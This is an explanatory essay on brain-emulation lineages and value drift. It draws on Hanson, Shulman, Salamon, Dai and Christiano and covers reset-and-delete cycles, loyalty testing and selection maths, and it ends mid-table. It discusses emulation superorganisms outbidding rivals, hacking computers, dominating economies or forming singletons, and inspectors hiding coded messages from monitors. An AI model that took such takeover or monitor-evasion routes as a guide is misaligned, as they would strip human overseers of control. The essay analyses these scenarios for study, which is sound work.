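# Would Competition Among Copied Brain Emulations Favour Those That Keep Their Values?

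## Brain emulations, copying and value drift

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have written about the idea for decades, largely because whoever holds an emulation could copy, pause, save, speed up or delete it. A population of emulated people could grow and shrink in ways that no human population does, and some kinds of people would become more common in it than others.

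Suppose a company scans one capable accountant (the "original") and starts a thousand copies of her. At first they all want the same things, but each then has different clients, colleagues and experiences. After a year, most still care about what she cared about, but some have decided that work is nearly all that matters, a few have become religious, and one or two no longer think much about her family. The company makes more copies of those that bring in the most money and deletes others to free their computers, and the next year starts with the new mix. If the company starts with many originals, the same selection happens between *lineages*. A lineage is all the copies that descend from one original, including copies of copies.

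Would this sorting favour the copies and lineages that take care to keep their goals? Would the originals recognise the goals that survive? The threat in both cases is *value drift*, a change in what an emulation or lineage ultimately wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed. A copy who stops caring about her children has almost certainly drifted, whereas learning a better way to file tax returns doesn't count as drift.

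### What counts as an emulation, and how near the technology is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a model fitted only to the accountant's past behaviour might share her stated opinions but diverge from her as soon as circumstances changed. This would not be value drift, because the error would have been in the model from the start.

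As of late 2026, researchers have mapped the fruit fly's nervous system but have not fully emulated it. In June, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's entire central nervous system, about 160,000 neurons. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a map of the male fly's by Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and partners. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, though The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model is based on one from 2024 and that the company had not released the new link to the body. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a wave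 of online demonstrations built on the male fly's map and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the neurons' electrical properties, so modellers have to guess or fit the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that a complete wiring map would cost $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, and names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

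### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the fullest account of what an economy of emulations would look like. Hanson calls an emulation an "em" and a lineage a "clan". He assumes that emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies textbook economics.

If an emulated accountant earns more in a day than it costs to rent the computer she runs on, someone can profit by starting another copy. Each extra copy adds to the supply of accountants, which lowers their pay, and to the demand for computers, which raises rents. People have a reason to keep adding copies until pay and rent are equal. In a human economy, such a gap can last for generations because raising and training a skilled worker takes two decades, whereas making another emulation takes about as long as copying a file.

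Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities once firms have scanned only about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after the old argument that population grows until people earn just enough to live on, and notes that most humans before the industrial era lived on similar wages. The emulations would have almost nothing left after paying to run themselves, but they could still spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings, without hunger or illness.

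At such wages, small differences between workers become decisive. Today an accountant who does 5 per cent less work than her neighbour may earn 5 per cent less, but she can carry on working. Suppose instead that a computer rents for 100 a day, copies from an established lineage earn exactly 100, and copies from a new lineage earn 105 in the same hours. The new lineage's owners can offer 103 for the computer and still make money, but at that rent every copy from the older lineage loses 3 a day. Carl Shulman (2010) concludes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that under perfect competition even a modest productivity advantage could let a new lineage outbid the others for the resources they need to exist.

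Hanson expects the result to be extreme concentration, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive lineages, whose originals were about as exceptional as today's heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. But his own figure allows more slack than Shulman's limiting case. If a worker creates several times the value of its hardware, it may have room for habits that earn nothing, including effort spent on maintaining its values. The rest of the argument depends heavily on how much slack there is.

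Two of Hanson's premises could fail. Governments could restrict copying, though he thinks this would take strong global coordination and a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. He also expected other kinds of artificial intelligence to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which would keep emulated labour in demand. In 2026 it looks unlikely that emulations will arrive before other AI passes that point, so the wage argument is best read as describing what happens if emulations exist and have work to sell.

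### The three conditions for selection

Natural selection occurs in any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer successors because of those differences. Emulations would meet all three conditions, in some respects more fully than animals do.

Emulations would differ first because they are copied from different people. Copies of the same person would also diverge as they had different experiences, and some variation would be deliberate. Shulman describes firms that put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of schooling, or alter the software to mimic drugs and neurosurgery, and then build the next generation from whichever copies perform best. Most such alterations would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might not, and those would spread.

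Emulations differ from animals most in what they inherit. A child gets half of each parent's genes and none of what the parent has learned, while a copied emulation starts with all of its source's memories, skills, habits and loyalties, including any acquired last week. Copying fidelity, meaning how closely a new copy's values match those of its source, is therefore close to perfect at the moment of copying. Values are more likely to change between one copying and the next, and any change then passes in full to every later copy of that emulation. An owner can avoid this by going back to a *template*, a saved state from before the change. There would be plenty to choose from, since Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time.

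Reproduction would be very unequal. Most of the emulations in Hanson's account are temporary. Someone starts a copy in the morning for a task that may take an hour, and the copy ends or retires by the close of its working day. These copies leave no successors, while a good template may have millions. A type's fitness, in the biological sense, is the rate at which it increases its running copies relative to its rivals, and here it depends mostly on earnings.

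A firm that wants good accountants cares whether they love their families only if that affects their work. But emulations are copied whole. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a limited set of adjustments, so nobody could copy an accountant's skill without the rest of her mind. If her lineage wins on skill, her politics and taste in music spread too. Values can therefore become common because they help a lineage earn, or because they are copied along with other traits that do.

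### Why single emulations are expected to drift

Emulations' values drift for the same reasons as people's, one of which is learning. Zanichelli and colleagues place brain models on a scale from simulation, where the network never changes, to emulation, where connections grow and disappear with experience. A brain model frozen on the day of the scan would keep its values perfectly, but it could not learn anything new, such as a client's name. If Hanson is right to assume that people will understand little about how brains work, engineers could not lock an emulation's values and leave the rest free to learn.

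Emulations also age subjectively. In Hanson's account, a typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it experiences a century in around five weeks. Most are at a subjective age of 50 or more, when he thinks productivity peaks. If the original was scanned as a student, the typical working copy has lived for decades since the scan. Hanson expects older emulations to prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, lie less and trust more. Many young people would be content to change in these ways, so not all of the change is drift in the strict sense. Psychologists have measured how much people's basic values change over a lifetime, and their figures are a better guide here than intuition. Ageing presumably also slows changes in values, because minds become less flexible as they adapt to one environment. Hanson expects emulations to become so inflexible that younger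 ones outcompete them and they retire after a few subjective centuries.

Coworkers also influence how copies change. Firms in this economy usually copy whole teams together, and in the larger labour markets team members socialise mostly with one another. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Two copies of the accountant placed in different teams would each adjust to their colleagues, as anyone does in a new job, and after a few years they might disagree about many things. Each would have some warning, because she could look at older copies of herself in the same line of work to see what she was likely to become.

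Short lives limit all three effects. If a copy exists for only an hour, its values have little time to change, and any changes are lost when it ends unless someone saves them. Shulman describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to accept deletion for the group's shared aims, whose members could agree to end before their values had time to diverge. Drift accumulates only in lines that run long enough, and do well enough, for someone to make templates from them.

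### Stability and content

Two different things can carry a population's values away from those of its originals. The emulations themselves may change, or some may multiply faster than others. An identity that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two exactly. Let $z$ be the strength of some value in a given emulation, $w$ the number of successors it leaves, and $\Delta z$ the difference between its successors' average and its own. The change in the population's average is then

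$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is selection: it is negative if emulations that hold the value strongly leave fewer successors. The second is change within lines of descent, and drift belongs there.

Suppose each of the thousand accountants has a score from 0 to 1 for how much weight she gives to life outside work. 900 of them score 0.5, and 100, who have become absorbed in the job, score 0.3, so the average is 0.48. The company keeps the 900 and makes two more copies of each of the 100. The average across the resulting 1,200 copies is 0.45, so selection alone has lowered it by 0.03 without any copy changing her values during the round. If every copy also loses 0.01 through a year of hard work, the average falls to 0.44. Preserving each copy's values perfectly through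 that year would have prevented only this last drop of 0.01.

Value *stability* concerns whether a lineage's later copies want what its earlier ones wanted, while value *content* concerns what the successful lineages want and how that compares with what the originals as a group wanted. One doesn't determine the other. A lineage might perfectly preserve the goals of an unusually ruthless original and spread them throughout the world. Another might drift considerably over subjective centuries yet stay within the range of ordinary human concerns. The values of originals whose lineages lose the bidding in the first year also disappear, even if their copies never drifted.

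Hanson predicts that emulations will tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable, calm and devoted to their work, perhaps for twelve hours of each subjective day. He expects people with these traits to be more productive. He is extrapolating to an economy that nobody has seen, and the details may well be wrong. But all these traits are common among people now, so selection among originals could move a population a long way towards them without any lineage changing its values.

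## The case that selection favours lineages that guard their values

Hanson expects conscientiousness and calm to spread because they help people earn. Carl Shulman argues that stable values would spread for the same reason. If a company could rely on every copy of the accountant to share her template's goals, it could use those copies in ways no firm can use ordinary employees, and her lineage would earn more than its rivals. Lineages would therefore profit from *guarding* their values, which means spending effort or giving up opportunities so that later copies keep the same goals.

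*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar Shulman gave at Oxford in January 2010, compares groups of copied emulations to social insects and multicellular bodies. A worker bee that dies defending the hive loses little in evolutionary terms, because the queen keeps producing the worker's relatives. The template has the queen's role in a superorganism of emulations, because the lineage can replace any copy while the template survives.

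### The cycle of copying and deletion

Suppose the accountant and all her copies are willing to be deleted. The company that runs them (or the lineage itself, if it rents its own computers) could then follow a cycle that Shulman pieces together from things anyone can do with software:

1. The company saves the accountant's state many times a day and finds out which saved state does the best work. The winner might date from a Tuesday morning when she was rested and had nothing on her mind. It becomes the template.
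2. Examiners start some copies from the template and test them for loyalty as well as skill. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software.
3. If the copies pass, the company starts as many more as it has work for.
4. Each copy works for a short time, perhaps an hour.
5. The company deletes each copy before it tires or its values diverge, and starts a fresh one from the template on the same computer. This replacement is a *reset*.

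Some jobs take longer than an hour. If a client's books take a day to understand, one copy can spend the day reading them. The company can then save her as a new template and start many copies from it, each to do one part of the audit. The new template includes an extra day of experience, so the examiners have to test it too.

The company would want resets even if it didn't care about her values, because fresh workers produce more. But a reset restores the whole mind, so it erases a new doubt about her career along with her tiredness. Anna Salamon says in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*: "Feel a little bit differently after a while? Oh well, reboot from disk." She added that "Big Brother" could also use resets to keep people's goals fixed, so the guardian of a lineage's values may be an outsider. MIRI (2014), the institute where she and Shulman worked, lists the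 talk as their joint work from a 2011 conference.

### What a lineage gains

The simplest gain is more output from the same hardware. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep. Suppose the accountant checks 10 tax returns in her best hour and 6 in an average one, and works twelve hours of each subjective day. An ordinary copy checks 72 returns a day. A computer that runs her best hour over and over checks 240, more than three times as many. Shulman says only that the gain might be severalfold for tasks that take under an hour. In real work, the gain would depend heavily on how long each fresh copy needed to work out what had been done and what to do next.

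Training can raise output repeatedly, whereas always working from the best hour raises it only once. If each round of training experiments raised output by 2 per cent, fifty rounds would multiply it by about 2.7. Shulman's experiments on thousands of copies are affordable only if the company can delete all but the best performers. A lineage whose members insisted on living would have to keep paying rent for the copies from every failed experiment. Some of the methods would also depend on how the person they were developed on thinks, such as an explanation of tax law that suits the accountant, so other lineages couldn't borrow them.

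Large lineages can also spread the cost of training over more copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that an emulation's wage in any job has to cover its hardware plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies. A course that costs 1 million adds 1,000 to the cost of each copy in a lineage of a thousand, but only 1 in a lineage of a million.

The gain most directly tied to values is that copies can trust each other's motives. Fresh copies of one template want the same things, and this stays true throughout their existence if they agree to end before they diverge. They could pool money, keep secrets or campaign for a law without anyone enforcing an agreement. Ordinary groups often fail at such projects because each member does better by leaving the effort to others.

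Shulman applies this to the problem of paying for the training experiments. A lineage that has spent a fortune on improving itself needs to earn the money back, but if its members copy themselves freely, their wages fall to the cost of hardware and their customers get most of the benefit. Software companies face a similar problem and rely on copyright. Shulman doubts that courts would protect lineages as well, since labour would be a far larger share of business costs than any program is today, making piracy more tempting. An early essay on emulations, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), had already suggested that families of copies might centralise their decisions about copying in order to control prices. In Shulman's version, members limit their copying because they share the lineage's aims.

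A lineage can limit its copying and still keep rivals out. Suppose other lineages must charge 100 for a day's work to pay the rent on their computers, and the improved accountants can do the same work for 50. If the accountants charge 99, the others can't pay their rent, and the improved lineage keeps 49 per day of work to spend on its next experiments. But a single copy that abandons this restraint could start an unlimited number of competitors. If there are 10,000 copies and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. Restraint in copying therefore requires much more reliable values than ordinary office work does.

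Shulman's most extreme example is a war between two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care mainly about their own survival. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. The self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, which is a strong reason not to strike. For the superorganisms, losing 90 per cent of their members would be no worse than a normal day's deletions, since they could start new copies as they built more hardware with the spoils. Growing back from a tenth takes between three and four doublings, or a few months in an economy that doubles every few weeks, as Shulman thinks this one might. A superorganism that could bear such losses might still never strike if it cared about the lives on the other side.

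Shulman attributes all these gains to shared values and a willingness to be deleted. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property rights and contracts could secure most of the gains more cheaply.

### Why an emulation would accept deletion

A firm that ran the accountant on 1,000 computers and reset each one hourly would delete 24,000 copies of her every subjective day. Emulations who care about their own survival would try to escape, or at least need guarding. Shulman thinks some people alive today have beliefs and values that would lead them to accept this.

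Some of these people have an unusual view of survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is whether memories, intentions and character link a later person to the earlier one, either directly or through an overlapping chain of such links. On this view, the later person need not be strictly the same individual. Parfit's best-known test case is a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

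Later figures are less favourable to him. In the 2020 survey (PhilPapers' *Survey Results*), 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent chose death, though the organisers warn against comparing the two years directly because the respondents differed. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which 27 per cent regarded as survival and 54 per cent as death. Emulations would probably be more accepting than philosophers in general, because people who think scanning would kill them are unlikely to volunteer for it.

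Neither question quite describes a reset. The traveller who steps out of the teletransporter remembers stepping in, whereas a fresh copy of the accountant remembers nothing of the hour that the deleted copy lived through. The two copies share a past only up to the moment the template was made. Shulman notes this gap, and suggests that people who emphasise psychological similarity might regard deletion as no worse than waking after a night of drinking with no memory of it. Hanson had made the same comparison in 1994, and predicted that evolution would favour emulations who took this view. The comparison is easier to accept for a lost hour than for a lost year. Short runs also limit drift, which helps Shulman's argument.

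Devotion to a cause could produce the same willingness in someone who regards deletion as death. Shulman writes that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies remained to take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they bring about, might approve of replacing herself with a copy that will do more good. Deleting one of many copies is also a small loss to the lineage. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson contrasts erasing a typical copy of some valuable software with erasing the last one, which might be an enormous loss.

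Such people may be rare, but a few capable ones would be enough, because each could be copied millions of times. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom, argues that it is easy to find people who would consent to copying with almost no assurances, such as egoists who don't identify with their copies. But egoists would be poor founders for a superorganism, because their copies would also be egoists, and each would object to its own deletion. Shulman's argument depends on people who would still agree to deletion when they are the copy being deleted.

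Even an emulation who cared only about her own future might found a lineage of this kind. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, who regards copies made from her as her future selves but feels nothing for copies made from anyone else, including her own siblings. She makes two copies, B and C, and cares about both equally. If they inherit her outlook unchanged, B will care about B's descendants and C about C's. B would then take something worth 1 to B even if C lost 3 as a result, and A, who cares about both, would count that as a loss of 2. A therefore has a reason to use the training methods described above to make B and C care equally about each other. This changes what her successors want, but it isn't value drift, because she chose it. Once she has made the change, she has good reason to want it to last.

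### How a modest advantage becomes dominance

In the earlier example, accountants who earned 105 a day could price those who earned 100 out of their computers. Resets could produce a much larger gap. The reset copies check 240 returns, and even if testing and early deletion used up half of that output, the remaining 120 would still be two-thirds more than the 72 from an ordinary copy. So a lineage can give up much of its output to guard its values and still have an advantage.

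The speed of the takeover follows from compound growth. Let $R$ be the number of copies inside the superorganism for each copy outside it, and $a$ the extra growth that its advantage allows in each round of copying. After $t$ rounds,

$$R_t = R_0\,(1+a)^t$$

If the superorganism starts as one emulation in a million and grows 5 per cent faster than the rest each generation, it makes up half the population after about 283 generations. With a two-thirds advantage, it takes about 27. An emulation's generation could be a few days or weeks, whereas a human family with a 5 per cent advantage would need some 7,000 years, by which time the conditions that favoured it would probably have changed. These figures assume that the lineage spends its earnings on more copies and keeps its advantage. A lineage that limited its numbers to protect profits would spread more slowly at first. But Shulman's conclusion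 doesn't depend on the exact figures. He thinks superorganisms of one sort or another could easily come to dominate an unregulated market and make up most of the emulation population.

Governments might forbid hourly deletion, and many people would surely want them to, but Shulman doubts that a national ban would last. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its output every three weeks while the other takes six. After a year the first economy is about 400 times as large as the second. The second country could drop its ban, or keep it and risk having the first country disarm it. It might also struggle to enforce the ban without emulated police officers, and Shulman points out that it might want superorganisms for that job because their values are stable.

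Salamon concludes more broadly that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state". She means that a world of many independent emulations, each living much as people do now, would soon turn into something else. One reason is that a lineage descended from a single person could take over computers by outbidding others or hacking. Another is that emulated researchers, running fast and in large numbers, could design artificial general intelligence (software with broadly human abilities that is not a copy of anyone) sooner than human researchers could. She acknowledges that moral objections might prevent people from testing and rebooting emulations in this way. Shulman would presumably reply that the objections would have to prevail in every powerful country at once.

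### Why almost any values would do

The cycle works whatever the accountant ultimately wants, so long as she accepts deletion and cooperates with her copies. The company gets the same reliable worker whether she is saving to build cathedrals, make her family rich or conquer her neighbours. Shulman says a government staffed by billions of copies of one saved state could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

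Shulman argues that selection would favour lineages that guard their values, because copies with predictable aims are easier to employ and coordinate. In terms of Price's equation, he claims that $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$ is positive, where $w$ is a lineage's fitness and $z$ measures how well it guards its values. If he is right, selection would make value drift rarer over time, but it would not favour kind lineages over cruel ones unless kindness affected their earnings.

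Willingness to be deleted is itself one of the values at stake, so the process reinforces itself. A copy that ran for years might come to cling to life and refuse the next reset. Frequent resets leave no time for that change, so she stays willing to be reset again. Her other values survive too, since a reset restores the template's love of cathedrals as exactly as it restores her concentration. Keeping these values takes no extra effort while the template stays the same, but it may take a lot when someone proposes to improve the template.

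### Alterations that pay but may change values

Shulman acknowledges that competition could push lineages to accept changes to the emulation software that raise output but carry some risk of insanity or altered values. Lineages that refuse such changes may fall below subsistence. Competition that had favoured lineages for guarding their values would then select against those that guard them too carefully.

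Suppose each round offers an alteration that makes a lineage grow 10 per cent faster but has a 2 per cent chance of changing its values in a way that testing misses. A hundred lineages accept every alteration and a hundred refuse them all. After fifty rounds, each lineage that refused has less than 1 per cent as many copies as each that accepted, and at subsistence wages it has probably disappeared. Only about 36 of the lineages that accepted still have their original values. A lineage that tested more thoroughly could do better, but only if the tests cost less than the advantage they protected. Selection would favour guarding values up to the point where further care costs more than it earns. It would protect loyalty to the lineage better than a value such as a love of cathedrals, because disloyal copies reduce the lineage's earnings.

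Shulman writes that, given enough time, such bargains could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered utterly devoid of value, an outcome Bostrom described in 2004. Superorganisms would have a strong reason to stop this before it went too far, and Shulman thinks they would be unusually well equipped to do so. They could form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different lineage, could agree to ban dangerous alterations and send out inspection teams with copies from both lineages. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public so nobody could hide a code in them, and regular resets would keep the inspectors from carrying away military secrets.

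Competition would continue until such an agreement took hold, and Shulman accepts that the population might by then have acquired "quite inhuman values". He suggests that people could improve the odds by selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence. Salamon points out in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that people could use existing knowledge of human psychology to begin choosing candidates in advance. Choosing benevolent candidates would matter only if their lineages stayed benevolent through the competition that followed.

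## The case that guarding values costs too much to win

Shulman's cycle is cheapest when the work never changes. The company can keep repeating the accountant's best hour, and her values stay the same because she has no time to learn anything. But governments rewrite tax law, clients ask for new services and rivals find better methods. To keep earning, a lineage has to let some of its copies learn, and then someone has to check whether learning has changed what they want.

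In his 2011 reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the drawbacks of keeping values aligned could easily outweigh the benefits, and that lineages could cooperate well without it. A separate argument, from discussions of AI, is that worrying about one's successors is itself a handicap because less worried rivals move faster. If either argument is right, the covariance between guarding values and fitness, which Shulman takes to be positive, could be close to zero or negative.

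### Values and skills in one brain

Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures the mind as a small, unchanging file of values plus other parts that determine how to act on them. An engineer could then give every part of a large system the same values as easily as different ones. Shulman's paper never mentions such a file, but an assumption like this would explain why he treats shared values as easy to achieve.

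Hanson replies that it is far from obvious that anyone could separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. He seems right about emulations. The accountant's dislike of cutting corners presumably depends on what she knows about clients, which mistakes she remembers making and how she feels when a column doesn't balance, so nobody could transfer it to a colleague on its own.

Shulman's cycle avoids the problem by copying whole minds. A thousand fresh copies share the template's values even if nobody knows where in the brain those values are. The problem comes back when the copies learn. Suppose one copy spends five years working on bankruptcies and another spends five years advising film studios. The company wants to keep both sets of skills, but the bankruptcy specialist may have become suspicious of everyone, and the film adviser may now care a lot about being liked. Hanson expects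 this in large systems generally. When the parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

Copies could slow the divergence by staying in touch and talking each other out of odd opinions, but the specialists would still spend their days on different work. Distance would also matter more to them than it does to us. Sending a message across the world and getting a reply takes a fifth of a second, which would feel like more than three minutes to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed.

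### What a single template gives up

The company could prevent all this by keeping one central template and making only brief copies of it. Hanson's main objection is that such a lineage would learn too slowly. The company may have no easy way to merge the bankruptcy specialist and the film specialist into one mind with both sets of skills, so it would have to choose one of them as the next template and lose what the other had learned. The copy that is best across all tasks may also be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task.

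Suppose there are ten kinds of accounting. A generalist produces 100 a day at any of them, while a specialist produces 130 at her own kind and 80 at the other nine, for an average of 85. A company that wants a single template would choose the generalist. A rival that uses ten specialist templates, one for each kind, gets 130 a day from every copy. When wages are close to the cost of hardware, that gap would put the first company out of business. Resets don't close the gap, because the rival can reset its specialists too. Hanson doesn't object to short-lived copies in themselves, which are common in his own account.

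His objection would be much weaker if people could merge minds. A bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connects the two halves of a human brain, and cutting it leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes that the reverse could work, with two brains connected through at least millions of links until each mind can consciously use whatever the other knows. In a lighter version, one mind receives the other's memories but keeps its own way of thinking. Making the links is a serious obstacle for living brains, since the implant the paper cites had only 96 electrodes, but between emulations the links would be software. For emulations, the harder part would be combining the changes that each mind's experience had made to its synapses. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they omit many details that only experiments can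 settle.

Even if merging worked, it would be better at combining skills than at preserving values. A brain stores what it learns across its synapses, so a company that combined the two specialists' changes might well get the suspicion and the need to be liked along with the expertise. Sotala and Valpola count the mixing of goals as a benefit, because merging lets two minds assure each other that they are committed to the same thing. But the merged mind's goals might not match the original template's, so the examiners would have to test it as they would a stranger.

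### Several templates in one lineage

Shulman could give a better answer. His paper already allows a company to save a copy as a new template after she has learned something, so a lineage can use more than one. It could train a separate template for each of the ten kinds of accounting, test them all for loyalty as well as skill, and start every worker fresh from the right one. The lineage would then match its rival's 130, and its workers' values could change only when it updated a template.

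The cost per worker depends on how many copies share each template. If a thorough examination of a template costs 1 million, it adds 1 to the cost of each worker in a trade that employs a million copies. In a trade with work for only twenty, such as insuring Norwegian fishing boats, it adds 50,000. The lineage must also pay for another examination whenever it retrains a template, so guarding values costs the most per worker in small trades that change fast.

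In a postscript to his reply, Hanson concedes part of this. He expects training to have an efficient scale, at which all the workers doing some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation. Those workers would find it easier to agree on values, so they could coordinate a bit better. He sees no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

The concession matters because a million workers could share one template, and they would all start with its values. But agreement between the bankruptcy template and the film template is only as reliable as the tests for it. The lineage could save money by testing each template only for loyalty. A commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that a superorganism's members don't need to agree about everything, so long as they put its needs above their own. Testing only for loyalty would, however, leave most of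 what the original cared about unguarded.

### Contracts in place of loyalty

Hanson also thinks Shulman overrates what shared values add. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and they often lost out to others who used resources more efficiently. Land could pass to better farmers without shared goals because farmers had property rights and could trade.

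Emulations could go further, because a copy can agree to the terms of her life before it begins. The accountant might accept that her next copy will start with enough money for a hundred days' rent and will end when that copy can no longer pay. The copy wakes up remembering that she agreed. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism. Lineages would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages' copies from robbing or enslaving their members, and applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort.

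Shared values don't guarantee coordination either. Two copies of the accountant may both want a client's return to reach the tax office on time, and each may assume that the other has sent it. They need a schedule, which people with quite different values can also follow.

Contracts work best when it is easy to check whether each side has kept them. A landlord knows when the rent hasn't arrived and can switch off the computer. It is much harder to know whether a weapons inspector has reported everything she saw, or whether one of 10,000 improved accountants has secretly sold a copy of herself. Shulman's strongest examples are also hard to check. So contracts would probably be enough for most ordinary work, while shared values would help most in security, government and secret research. Since most emulations would do ordinary work, selection for guarding values may be weaker than Shulman suggests.

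Hanson is less convincing about the limits of loyalty. He notes that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams, and infers that making human minds even more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility. But the members of those teams each had their own children and interests, so evolution would have favoured less than complete loyalty even if more loyalty didn't reduce agility. That pressure is much weaker among copies of one template. Selection might therefore make copies more loyal with little loss of other abilities, though nobody knows how it would affect the rest of the mind.

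He also argues that if more value sharing pays, groups with shared values should become somewhat larger than today's but not include the whole world. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, gives a reason to expect a bigger change. To conquer more land, a pharaoh had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. A digital mind could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If problems like the pharaoh's have kept empires small, digital minds might form much larger groups. But Hanson's point about scale is mainly a reply to Shulman's claims about a singleton. Selection could favour lineages that guard their values and still leave thousands of them competing.

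### Why caution slows a lineage

Guarding values takes time, in addition to the money spent on tests and the skills lost to standardisation. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, an online discussion about AI, argued that competition favours people who think their values are easy to pass on. Someone who wants to fill the universe with pleasure, and considers that a simple goal, will hand power to a new kind of AI as soon as it works, while someone who thinks human values are complicated will want to check first. People with short planning horizons also move quickly, because they care about rewards such as academic fame and don't mind what their creations do in the far future.

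Dai calls the result value drift, by which he means that the values of humanity as a whole change, even if no individual's do. In Price's equation, this effect belongs to the selection term. The same could happen between lineages of emulations. Shulman accepts that a lineage that refuses every risky alteration will probably disappear. Dai's argument implies that a lineage may also disappear if it adopts all such alterations but tests each one first.

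Suppose a profitable alteration appears every ten weeks, and lineages that have adopted it grow 10 per cent faster each week than those that haven't. A careful lineage tests each alteration for three weeks before adopting it. Every ten weeks, its size relative to a rival that adopts at once falls by about a quarter. If the two started equal, after two years the careful lineage is about 6 per cent of the rival's size, even though it has by then adopted all the same alterations.

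The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed Dai's conclusion that only a singleton could prevent this. He agreed that passing on values that are hard to write down is a real problem, but he thought people could work on it directly and saw no good reason to be so confident that they would fail. The two disagree largely about how long careful people have to wait. Dai expects AI to advance in spurts, each with a new design, so that much of the safety work for each design can't begin until it exists.

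That reasoning applies less well to emulations. Their basic design is the human brain. If Hanson is right that people will find only a limited set of useful adjustments to it, examiners could prepare most of their tests in advance. A careful lineage could also wait to see how an alteration affected its rivals before adopting it. But Shulman expects some improvements to work only on the person they were developed for, and a lineage would have to test those on its own copies.

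After a large initial effort to learn how to check its successors, a lineage might also need only a trivial share of its resources for each further check. This is plausible if the minds it examines stay much the same. If they keep improving, the examiners are always trying to understand candidates at least as clever as themselves, and the test that worked on the last template may miss something in the next.

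### An intermediate level of care

A lineage that saves time by never checking its successors' values may have many successors, but few of them may want what it wanted. Checking slows copying but leaves a larger share of successors with the lineage's values. This trade-off suggests that an intermediate level of checking would give a lineage the most descendants who share its values.

Let $f$ be the share of a lineage's successors that keep its values in each round of copying, and $W(f)$ the number of successors that each copy leaves when the lineage is that careful. If a lineage starts with one copy and changed values never change back, the number that still hold the original values after $t$ rounds is

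$$N_t = \big(f\,W(f)\big)^t$$

More care raises $f$ and usually lowers $W$. It pays, by this count, as long as raising $f$ by 1 per cent lowers $W$ by less than 1 per cent. Three invented lineages show how this can favour the middle:

| Lineage | Successors per copy each round | Share that keep its values | All copies after ten rounds | Copies with the original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.0 | 60% | 1,024 | 6 |
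| Moderate | 1.6 | 90% | 110 | 38 |
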